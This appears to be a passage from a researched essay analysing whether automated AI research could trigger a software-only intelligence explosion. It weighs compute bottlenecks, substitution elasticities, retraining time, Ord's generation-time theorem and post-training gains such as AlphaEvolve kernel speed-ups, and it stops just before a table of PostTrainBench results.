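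Acceleration stops well before research reaches the ceiling. In the growth equation, the loop accelerates only while r, multiplied by the percentage that 1 per cent more labour adds to research, is above 1. That percentage starts at 0.5 with equal weights and falls as labour becomes plentiful. Suppose r is 3 when labour and compute grow together, so that the product starts at 1.5 and the loop accelerates. With σ at 0.83, the product falls to 1 once labour has grown 32-fold. Research is then about four times its original rate, compared with a ceiling of 32 times, and from that point software improves at a declining percentage rate.

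### Borrowing a number from factories

Estimating how low the ceiling is requires an estimate of σ. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* borrows Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch concludes that a value this low would end a software-only singularity before efficiency had improved tenfold.

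With equal weights, a σ of 0.7 gives a ceiling of about 5. (Davidson gets 6 because he rounds ρ.) Davidson says he isn't sure how Epoch arrived at "less than an order of magnitude", but the test for acceleration gives a similar answer. With r at 3 and σ at 0.7, the loop stops accelerating once labour has grown about fivefold, which is also a fivefold gain in software efficiency if the two rise in proportion.

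Among the kinds of software Epoch has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but as Epoch acknowledges, it doesn't show whether more labour could have replaced them. Epoch also observes that decades of better programming tools have brought research only marginal gains, though this observation predates the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

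Epoch knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research and acknowledges that the true value could be 1 or higher. It still considers a software-only singularity unlikely by default, because inputs in other industries usually can't replace one another that easily. Davidson has heard that economists' estimates of ρ outside AI research range from −1.2 to −0.15, equivalent to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. These values imply ceilings from roughly 2 to 100.

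### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts, with good reason, that estimates from other industries are reliable enough to use here. Besides the usual measurement problems, the studies often cover periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it a thousandfold or more. No one has tested the CES function over such a range, and he suspects that economists use it mainly because its mathematics is convenient. But his criticism only removes a reason to believe in a low ceiling, without supplying a reason to believe in a high one.

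Another reply is that bottlenecks ease over time. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff can't make good use of the extra workers with the same machines, but over the years it can adopt methods that suit a larger workforce. The economist Charles Jones proposed in 2003 that this is why long-run estimates of σ are closer to 1. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. This reply only partly holds, because finding out which new methods work is itself research, and some of it would need experiments.

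Davidson also mentions an extreme case in which labour replaces compute entirely, with unlimited AI researchers doing an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. He admits that this isn't feasible. It also wouldn't help with a fixed stock of chips, because the researchers run on chips too, and doing the arithmetic this way would use far more compute than running the experiment.

Factory data also cover hiring more workers, not better or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. That is above the ceiling of 5 implied by the manufacturing figure, so if the researchers are right, the figure can't describe AI research. The survey is weak evidence because it contains only eight guesses, but unlike the factory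 data, it is about AI research.

Davidson gives more weight to a broader version of this argument. After talking to AI researchers about what unlimited labour could do, he finds it implausible that the maximum speed-up is below 10-fold, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30-fold. Researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, abandon bad ones early and make every part of the software more efficient, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities.

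A thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports a similar figure. It compares three imaginary companies that use the same total chip time. A rushed company uses 500 million H100s (Nvidia AI chips) for about a week. An ordinary company uses 10 million for a year, and an automated one uses 200,000 for the equivalent of 50 years. The automated company also has 50 times as many staff as the ordinary one, all world-class. If the ordinary company would be at least ten times as fast as the rushed one, automation should bring at least a similar gain, and the best guess is about 20-fold.

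These arguments make ceilings of 2 or 4 hard to believe. But the arguments are still guesses about a kind of company that has never existed, and even a ceiling of 30 would not be high enough to remove the problem. Davidson's preferred range for σ is 0.83 to 1. He says the choice within that range matters little until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. That threshold seems too high, because the table's results for the two ends of the range already differ threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold.

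Davidson also objects to the assumption that research is only as strong as its weakest link. Small experiments might turn out to predict large ones, better programs around a model might greatly improve what it can do, or AI systems might generate the data that trains their successors. A company would need only one of these routes to work without much compute. One of them might, but listing several doesn't show that any would lead to enough progress.

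His most important reply is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that each experiment takes less compute as software improves. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many tests on models of that ability. Labour and the number of experiments then both grow, whereas the sceptic treats the second as fixed.

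A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are "near-frontier" ones, close in size to the company's largest training runs. If such an experiment always takes 1 per cent of the company's compute, better algorithms don't let the company run more of them. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. He argues that software progress would have slowed if those experiments were a bottleneck, and that it has not slowed.

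That history is less reassuring than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from applying a few inventions at ever larger scale, which could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new ones. Josephson answers Davidson differently, arguing that "small" experiments have become much larger. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small compared with GPT-4's full training run, but very large by the standards of a few years earlier. Such mid-sized tests may have been big enough to identify the important ideas.

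After weighing the objection, which he does not claim to have refuted, Davidson puts the chance of a very large explosion at only 10 to 40 per cent.

### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI companies instead of using estimates from factories. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

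The method relies on how companies respond to prices. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more compute and fewer people when compute gets cheaper. If the price of compute falls by 1 per cent relative to that of researchers, the amount of compute per researcher rises by σ per cent. A large σ means that compute can easily substitute for researchers.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ using two measures of the compute input. The first is total research compute, which gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and compute are excellent substitutes. The second is the number of near-frontier experiments that this compute could support, which they calculate by dividing research compute by the compute used to train models that year. This gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable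 from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

These values lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion. If σ is above 1, compute stops mattering in the long run, and an explosion requires r to be above 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of r counts towards that condition, and Ho and Whitfill estimate that it is below 1. If σ is below 1, self-sustaining acceleration requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If they did, even an unchanging team of human researchers could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

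The same record can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. A tenfold change in relative price has caused a hundredfold change in the mix, so σ is 2. But suppose the company's largest training run also becomes 100 times bigger. An experiment at 1 per cent of that size now takes 100 times as much compute, so it costs ten times as much as before relative to researchers. If the company still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the higher price, σ is 0 when measured using experiments instead of raw compute.

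Real companies similarly spent a growing share of their budgets on chips as chips became much cheaper relative to wages. This could mean that they were replacing labor with cheaper compute, if compute is treated as the input, or that they were paying more and more for experiments they couldn't do without, if the input is near-frontier experiments.

Whitfill and Wu test how much the results depend on their choices:

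| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Only price changes linked to local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They call the estimates qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. There is a good reason to adjust the price of compute for better algorithms, which let the same chips run more experiments. Compute has in effect become cheaper even faster than rental prices show, so the companies' response looks weaker relative to the fall in price. A σ of 0.89 would still allow a speed-up of roughly 300-fold with equal weights, so the bottleneck would be mild for a long time. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it can't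 rule out a value below 1 either.

The near-frontier estimate has a deeper problem because Whitfill and Wu had no record of each company's research compute. They had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run constant, and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. Training compute also ends up on both sides of the equation, so the very close statistical fit is little evidence that the equation is right.

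The other data are rough too. Staff counts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The figures also end before AI agents did much research, and they don't account for differences in researchers' ability.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the raw-compute version and the one that accounts for the size of training runs. The raw-compute version has better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ, and doing so reduced σ from 2.58 to about zero. This is evidence against raw compute as the right measure, but it isn't decisive, because if both equations are wrong, adding another variable can make the estimate worse.

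### Do useful experiments have to keep up with the largest models?

The disagreement over σ is about what researchers can learn from small experiments. In a software-only explosion, the largest training run can't use more chips, but better algorithms keep making the resulting model more capable. As software improves, each test takes less chip time if researchers can improve that model by testing ideas on much weaker ones, but as much as before if they have to test on models nearly as capable as the latest.

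Whitfill and Wu explain that better algorithms don't solve the problem in the second case, because they help training and experiments equally. Suppose a new algorithm lets every chip do the equivalent of twice as much work. The company's research chips can then do twice as much, but its newest model is also trained with twice as much, so a test at 1 per cent of that model's scale needs twice as much too. The number of tests the company can run therefore stays the same.

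The company could get around a shortage of compute for experiments in at least two ways. First, the AIs doing the research might become better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests. If tests a thousandth the size of the largest run are good enough, the company can run a thousand times as many of them as full-sized ones. A one-time gain doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, but steadily improving predictions would keep increasing the number of useful experiments the company could run. Second, the company could pause work on more capable models and only reduce the compute needed to train and run the existing one. Each advance would then let experiments use less compute, and the company could later use its much larger AI workforce to build a better model. This would start as an explosion in efficiency rather than in intelligence, and it assumes that the existing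 model is capable enough to keep finding improvements.

Evidence from past inventions favours the sceptics, at least for the largest gains. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, appeared in 2019. Researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, and saw little benefit. It became valuable once models were much larger. Josephson and his colleagues classify it as "compute-dependent", meaning that it brings little or nothing at small scale. They tested several improvements on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that also work at small scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The published gains from compute-dependent advances are 10 to 50 times or more, and nearly all the advances of this kind that they could find were the Transformer and its derivatives.

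The experiments used models of only one small size, so the classification rests partly on published work. They also did not cover post-training, where researchers often run many experiments on smaller models.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from a company with limited access to advanced chips, shows that scarce compute doesn't stop progress. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 31 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most effective innovations were compute-dependent. The company needed less compute than its competitors, but still enough to train a very large model.

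Small-scale experiments don't always show which ideas will work at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. It adds that training GPT-2 on human feedback, or to reason at length, would probably have been a waste of time. Someone could have had either idea years earlier, but only testing it on a more capable model could have shown that it was worth pursuing.

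This last example is less damaging to the hypothesis than it seems. Training on human feedback requires a sufficiently capable model, and better software reduces the compute needed to train one. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, researchers could test such ideas on a model like GPT-4 with a hundredth of the original compute. Compute would become a bottleneck again only if each new set of important ideas required a more capable model than the last. This seems to have happened several times in the past, but that doesn't mean it must continue.

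Erdil (2025) argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that most important innovations depend on compute, so there is no reason to expect software to keep improving at its current rate if compute stops growing. He also calls his arguments against a software-only singularity "not very strong".

Epoch considers possible ways around a limit on training compute. Researchers might find methods that work very well at the present scale despite looking poor in small tests, or many modest improvements that help at every scale. Better training data might also depend less on scale than better algorithms do. Epoch suspects that the new methods are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. A proponent can reply that nobody has yet had millions of expert AI researchers looking for them. Epoch concluded that an explosion was less likely than it had previously thought,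 but did not rule it out.

### Letting software improve both inputs

The ceilings in the first table come from holding the number of useful experiments fixed while labour grows. The CES function describes how much research a given mix of inputs produces at one moment. By itself, it doesn't include the effect of that research on how much the same chips can do next month. An alternative equation builds this in by letting software multiply both inputs:

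growth rate of A = (A^a × K)^κ × (A^d × L)^λ / A^β

K now stands for the chips that run experiments and L for the chips that run AI researchers, and both stay fixed. The exponent a is the percentage by which 1 per cent better software raises the number of useful experiments those chips can run, and d is the same for research labour. κ (kappa) and λ set how much each input contributes to progress, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Collecting the powers of A shows that growth accelerates if

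aκ + dλ > β

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI show how much depends on a. Their r of 0.96 is the sum of about 0.64 for compute (κ/β) and 0.32 for labour (λ/β). After dividing by β, the left side of the condition must exceed 1.

| Gain in experiments (a) | Gain in labour (d) | Result (threshold is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.28 |

The first row is Ho and Whitfill's labour-only return, which assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute experiments need. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, the return triples. The last two rows use Forethought's estimate that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the research workforce twice. With that estimate, the loop accelerates if compute per experiment falls as fast as software improves, and fades if it doesn't fall at all.

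This equation favours the hypothesis in one respect, because it multiplies the inputs together, so plentiful labour can always partly make up for scarce experiments, as when σ is 1. A stricter version combines the inputs with the CES function instead, with σ below 1. The input that grows more slowly then limits progress in the long run, and the loop accelerates only if r times the smaller of a and d is above 1. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 0.96, this condition narrowly fails even if the compute needed per useful experiment falls at the full rate. It holds easily with their central estimate of 1.9 from papers on language models. If the compute needed per useful experiment never falls, a is zero and the condition fails however high r is.

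## Retraining time as a brake

Most models of a software explosion rely on an equation in which every improvement enlarges the research workforce as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a better pretraining method doesn't enlarge the workforce until the company has trained a new model with it, which takes months. If a company has to train each generation of AI researchers from scratch and a run takes three months, the feedback loop can't complete more than four cycles a year, however good the researchers are. If each generation could design a successor at most twice as good as itself, progress couldn't exceed sixteenfold a year, even if the design work took no time.

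Chan and colleagues count slow processes of this kind among the four main frictions that could prevent an explosion, and think training runs are probably the most important of them. They also say that nobody has direct evidence of how far training time slows progress.

### How long training runs last

In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training time for leading language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. The estimate was based on 38 models that were each among the five largest when they came out. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a run can take three months or more.

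There is an economic limit to this trend, which Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start training now, or wait for better chips and methods and train for less time. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, the best length for the run is

L = 1/g

years. Anyone who trains for longer loses to a competitor who starts later with better technology. Epoch AI's 2025 update puts software progress at threefold a year and the improvement in chips per dollar at 1.35-fold. As continuous rates these add up to 1.4, so the longest sensible run is about 8.6 months. On the trend at the time, leading companies would reach that limit around May 2027, though the 90 per cent interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

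The same formula suggests that runs would shorten during a software explosion. With a fixed stock of chips, only software progress counts, and L is about 1.44 times the software doubling time. If software doubled every six months, the best run would last almost nine months. If it doubled every month, roughly the pace Forethought expects after full automation, the best run would last about six weeks. Cutting a three-month run to six weeks halves its compute, but at that pace one month of software progress would make up for the loss.

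The formula is limited as a forecast because it assumes that the company can't switch to a better method partway through a training run, and because it maximises effective compute by a deadline, which may not be what a company wants during an intelligence explosion. It does show that a three-month training run is a choice that depends on how fast everything else is progressing.

### Spending a gain on speed

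Eth and Davidson make the same point in Forethought's report. During an explosion, a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished, so companies would have a strong reason to shorten training, and better training methods would let them do so. If a new method needs an eighth of the compute, a company whose training runs take three months can train a much better model in that time, an equally good model in about 11 days, or something in between.

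If each training run is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage, the total time stays below a fixed limit, however many runs there are. With a first run of two months, that limit is 20 months if each run is 10 per cent shorter than the last, and eight months if each is 25 per cent shorter. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They admit that the question is open, because companies might need all of each gain to keep the models improving fast enough, leaving none to shorten the runs.

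Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much the need to shorten training runs would slow acceleration. In its initial case, software has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. To double the speed of the whole cycle, a company must also halve its training time, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The proportional delay is greater in more explosive cases. If software progress would otherwise become twice as fast after one doubling, retraining raises the requirement to two.

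That count leaves out one cost. Finding the sixth doubling makes later ideas harder to find, just as the other five do, but it adds nothing to the research workforce. In the standard growth equation, with research labour proportional to the effective compute of the training run, the number of doublings needed to double the speed of the cycle rises from 1/(λ − β) to

(1 + λ) / (λ − β)

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the number rises from five to eight rather than six. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, it rises from five to ten. Retraining therefore slows the loop more than the simple count suggests. But the threshold stays the same, because the loop still accelerates whenever λ is greater than β.

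### Five generations, three ways

Suppose a company's AI researchers take three months to find an eightfold gain in training efficiency, and training the next model takes another three. If the company puts the whole gain into a better model, it has the equivalent of eight times as many researchers. With λ at 0.6, they work about 3.5 times as fast. With β at 0.4, the next eightfold gain is 2.3 times as hard to find, so finding it takes 66 per cent as long.

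The company can also split each gain between shorter training runs and better models. If it makes every run 23 per cent shorter than the last, the new model is equivalent to 6.2 times as many researchers instead of eight times as many, and the research phase also shrinks by 23 per cent. The table shows the length of each generation in months, including research and training.

| Use of each eightfold gain | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
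|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better models, with no retraining needed | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| Better models only, three-month runs | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 22.7 |
| Better models and shorter runs | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 16.9 |

If the company never shortens its training runs, research soon takes almost no time and training fills nearly all the time between generations. If it splits the gains between better models and shorter runs, its models are somewhat weaker after five generations, but a sixth takes only six more weeks and more than makes up the difference. Putting all the gains into shorter runs would be self-defeating, because the AI workforce would never improve while ideas kept getting harder to find.

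If these patterns continued forever, the loop without retraining would reach infinity after about nine months, and the loop with split gains after about 23 months. The loop with three-month runs would never reach it. On these figures, retraining with split gains makes the explosion take about two and a half times as long.

Forethought's simulation produces a similar result. It starts with a newly trained system that can do all AI research, at a time when software is improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model.

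| Doublings before software progress is twice as fast | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In every case, retraining at least doubles the time an explosion takes, and it roughly triples that time when the first training run took 100 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs already take a month or less, or improvements that need no retraining are large.

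The simulation doesn't fully test the objection that each model needs training from scratch, because the company keeps adding training to a single model. But retraining also takes half the company's compute, whereas in the comparison case all of it goes into research, so part of the slowdown comes from having less compute for research rather than from waiting.

According to Forethought, the simulated delay is much larger than 20 per cent because the simulation assumes that full automation arrives while training runs still take months. The simple count assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as automation speeds up research, so runs are already short by the time research is fully automated. Runs were getting longer until at least mid-2025, which fits the simulation better. But companies had little reason to hurry before AI began to speed up their research, so the trend could reverse.

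All these estimates also assume that a run needing half the compute takes half the time. Training is a long series of small updates to the model, and each update can start only after the previous one finishes. At some point, spreading less work over the same chips stops saving time. Forethought says retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't divide the work finely enough.

### Growth without a vertical asymptote

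Ord examines what happens if the time taken to go round the loop can't shrink indefinitely. He calls this time, which every feedback loop has, the generation time, by analogy with the spread of a disease, where it is the time between one infection and the next. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound takes that long to cross the room. A smooth curve describes the result well because the steps are so short, but it is a much worse description of a loop whose steps last for months.

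In the earlier equation, the speed of progress is A², and A rises smoothly from 2 to infinity in half a unit of time. If progress instead arrives in steps, one per unit of time, and each step adds A² to A, the values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and the next is more than ten trillion.

This growth is faster than any exponential, because the number of digits roughly doubles at each step, while exponential growth adds about the same number of digits each time. But every value is finite, and only a finite number of steps fit in before any given date, so the curve never reaches infinity in finite time. Larger gains per step wouldn't change that, and neither would shorter steps, as long as they never fell below some minimum length.

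Ord turns this into a theorem. When progress comes in steps, capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the gains in capability add up to an infinite total

If the generation times add up to infinity, the loop completes only finitely many trips before any date, and each trip adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability stays below that total even after infinitely many trips. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many trips finish by a certain date and carry capability past every finite level.

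A singularity requires generation times to shrink quickly enough that their sum is finite. If successive generations take ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. If they take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, the times approach zero but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. The capability gains don't have to grow. Adding 1 in every generation is enough, and so is adding 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, because those gains also add up to infinity.

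Very large gains can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord describes a loop in which each trip multiplies A by 2^A, but which has no singularity because the generation time falls only as 1/n, where n is the number of the trip. A loop whose nth trip adds just 1/n to A does have a singularity if its generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

The comparison also shows how little we can infer about earlier events from knowing that a loop ends in a singularity. If A starts at 1, the loop without a singularity raises it to a number with 620 digits after four trips, while the loop with a singularity raises it by only about 14 after a million trips. The loop without a singularity is therefore a far greater concern for anyone worried about dangerous capabilities.

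### Solomonoff's four years, with and without a floor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published the best-known example of a shrinking generation time in 1985. Computers were doubling in speed about every two years. He reasoned that if AI systems did the research behind that progress, each doubling would make them think twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. The doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on. The total is four years, at which point computing speed would become infinite.

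Solomonoff was writing about chips, but the same arithmetic applies to any loop whose generations keep getting shorter. The table compares his sequence with one in which no doubling can take less than a month.

| Doubling | Length in Solomonoff's sequence | Finished after | Length with a one-month floor | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
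| 5th | 1.5 months | 46.5 months | 1.5 months | 46.5 months |
| 6th | 23 days | 47.3 months | 1 month | 47.5 months |
| 10th | 34 hours | just under 48 months | 1 month | 51.5 months |
| 18th | 8 minutes | just under 48 months | 1 month | 59.5 months |

Solomonoff's sequence and the one with a one-month floor on doubling time are identical for nearly four years. At the end of the fourth year, Solomonoff's computers are infinitely fast, while those with the floor are 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on, the computers with the floor double in speed every month, which is ordinary exponential growth. But by the end of the fifth year they are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start, and each month brings as much progress as the first two years did.

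Solomonoff's conclusion doesn't depend on exact halving. According to Ord, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec later found that the intervals can shorten much more slowly and still produce a singularity. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first generation takes two years, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

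Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops in AI research might take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the program that runs it. Others take months, such as designing a better pretraining run, or decades, such as replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. The shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects them to soon stop producing gains unless the other parts improve too. This is a judgement about engineering rather than a result of the theorem, and he gives no figure for the minimum generation time.

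If generation time has a floor, Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress would begin as exponential growth at the pace of human research. It would then accelerate as AI shortened the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential once that time stopped falling, and finally level off as capability approached its limit. This assumes that each generation improves AI by the same percentage. If the percentage kept growing, progress would continue to accelerate even after generation time reached its floor.

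### What a minimum generation time rules out

Ord's argument undermines any date on which a model predicts infinite capability, including the 19 months in the calculation based on Chan and colleagues' figures and every number in Forethought's simulation. Such dates can still help compare cases.

Retraining time also makes accelerating growth weak evidence of a coming singularity. Capability could grow by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on indefinitely without a singularity, though an economist using the standard equation might infer one. A falling doubling time can mislead in the same way, because it may reflect larger gains per generation rather than shorter generations. In the stepwise A² example, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays constant.

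Strictly, no measurement over a limited period can settle the question, because the theorem depends on what happens over infinitely many trips around the loop. Ord still treats measured returns above the usual threshold as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants to know how quickly and how far generation times can fall.

Whether progress appears to go to infinity also depends on how it is measured. If an AI system became perfectly reliable at a set of tasks, the average time it worked before making a mistake would go to infinity, but the share of tasks it got right would only reach 100 per cent. Ord says that METR's time horizons are somewhat like the first measure. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack abilities that the test doesn't cover.

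Retraining time does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration, or years of progress within months. Ord himself warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

A minimum retraining time might even create a danger of its own. If each round of improvement still takes three months but brings a larger gain than the last, the company releases models at the same rate, but each differs more from its predecessor. Chan and colleagues allow for such widening gaps when they describe training time as a friction. Ord warns that with bigger jumps between models, society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived.

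Generation time is easier to measure than most quantities in this debate because a company knows when its training runs start and finish. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report it, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If training runs get shorter well before full automation, retraining should cause a delay closer to Forethought's 20 per cent than to the threefold delay in its simulation.

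## Improvements that bypass pretraining

A company can improve its automated researchers without training a new model by fine-tuning the existing one, giving it better tools or running it more cheaply. The whole AI workforce can then benefit within days or weeks. Large gains of this kind would shorten the delay that retraining causes in Forethought's simulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that repeatedly improving one model through post-training might avoid long training runs, but say it is unclear how far this could go.

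### Running more copies on the same chips

A program that runs the same model with less computation enlarges the AI workforce as soon as engineers install it. Much of that computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, which small programs called kernels carry out on the chips. Experts take a long time to improve a kernel, but the result is easy to measure, so the work is well suited to automation.

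AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, does this kind of work by trial and selection. It keeps a population of programs and has a language model alter some of the better ones (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, then scores the new versions.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's agent of the same name made an important kernel in the company's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The agent also sped up a kernel for attention, the step in which a Transformer relates words to one another, by up to 32.5 per cent. It discovered a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide compute on average. The paper notes that the faster training applied to the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on, so the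 feedback loop was already complete on a small scale.

The gains were small because each kernel accounts for only part of training time. If a 23 per cent speed-up saves 1 per cent of training time, the kernel took up about 5 per cent of that time, which is the most that any speed-up of the kernel could save. Doubling training efficiency would take 69 gains of 1 per cent. To match the historical pace of one doubling every eight months, AlphaEvolve would have to find a gain of that size every three or four days. A large AI workforce might manage that, since Google DeepMind says the agent cut kernel work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. But the code gets harder to improve as it approaches the limits of the chips.

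Another way to run more copies is to fine-tune a small model to imitate a large one, which researchers call distillation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT in many areas, and the fine-tuning took about 2.5 per cent as much compute as its original training. Distillation can't improve a company's best model, because it needs a better model to imitate, but it can produce a smaller model that has most of the best model's ability and takes less compute to run.

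Past gains in runtime efficiency overstate what a company could achieve without pretraining. Forethought cites an OpenAI finding that the computation needed to run image-recognition systems at a fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. That finding compares different networks, each of which required its own training.

### Better tools and longer thinking

A model can also become more useful when it learns to use a web browser, or when a surrounding program splits a problem into steps and gives them to several copies of the model. These gains are hard to compare because they are measured on different tests. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each one to a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the unimproved model would have needed to score as well. If a model with a browser matches one without a browser that was trained with five times as much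 compute, the gain is 5.

These gains are calculated from published results rather than new experiments, and many are lower bounds. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Same |
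| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent program that tries many approaches | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Learning from its own checked coding puzzles | Over 22 on a coding test | 0.04% | Same |
| Learning from human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Same |

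When the number of chips is fixed, the compute needed to run a method (last column) matters as much as the gain. Step-by-step reasoning makes each AI researcher better but takes ten times as much compute, so the same chips can run only a tenth as many researchers. If each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of the workforce, as Forethought estimates, a ninefold gain is equivalent to 81 times as many researchers, or about eight times as many after accounting for the extra compute. If each doubling is worth only one doubling of the workforce, the company ends up slightly worse off. It could still use the compute-heavy methods for the few decisions where a better answer matters most.

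The gains are also narrower than those from pretraining, and nobody knows how large they would be if combined. Davidson and colleagues describe six changes that the developers of AlphaCode, a programming system, made in sequence. Together, the changes raised the share of problems solved by a one-billion-parameter version from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent. The first three together added almost nothing, and the last slightly lowered the score.

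### Agents that train other models

Fine-tuning needs well-chosen examples, such as worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, its attempts are scored, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. People have usually chosen the examples, tasks and scoring rules, and they would slow the feedback loop unless AI took over that work.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can post-train models. Each agent was given a small base model (one that has only been pretrained), a test on which to improve the model's score, internet access, one H100 chip and ten hours. The agents received no training data or starter code. There were 28 jobs, one for each pairing of four base models with seven tests. The best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) adds results for newer agents. The table gives average scores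 in per cent, with the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models in the last row.

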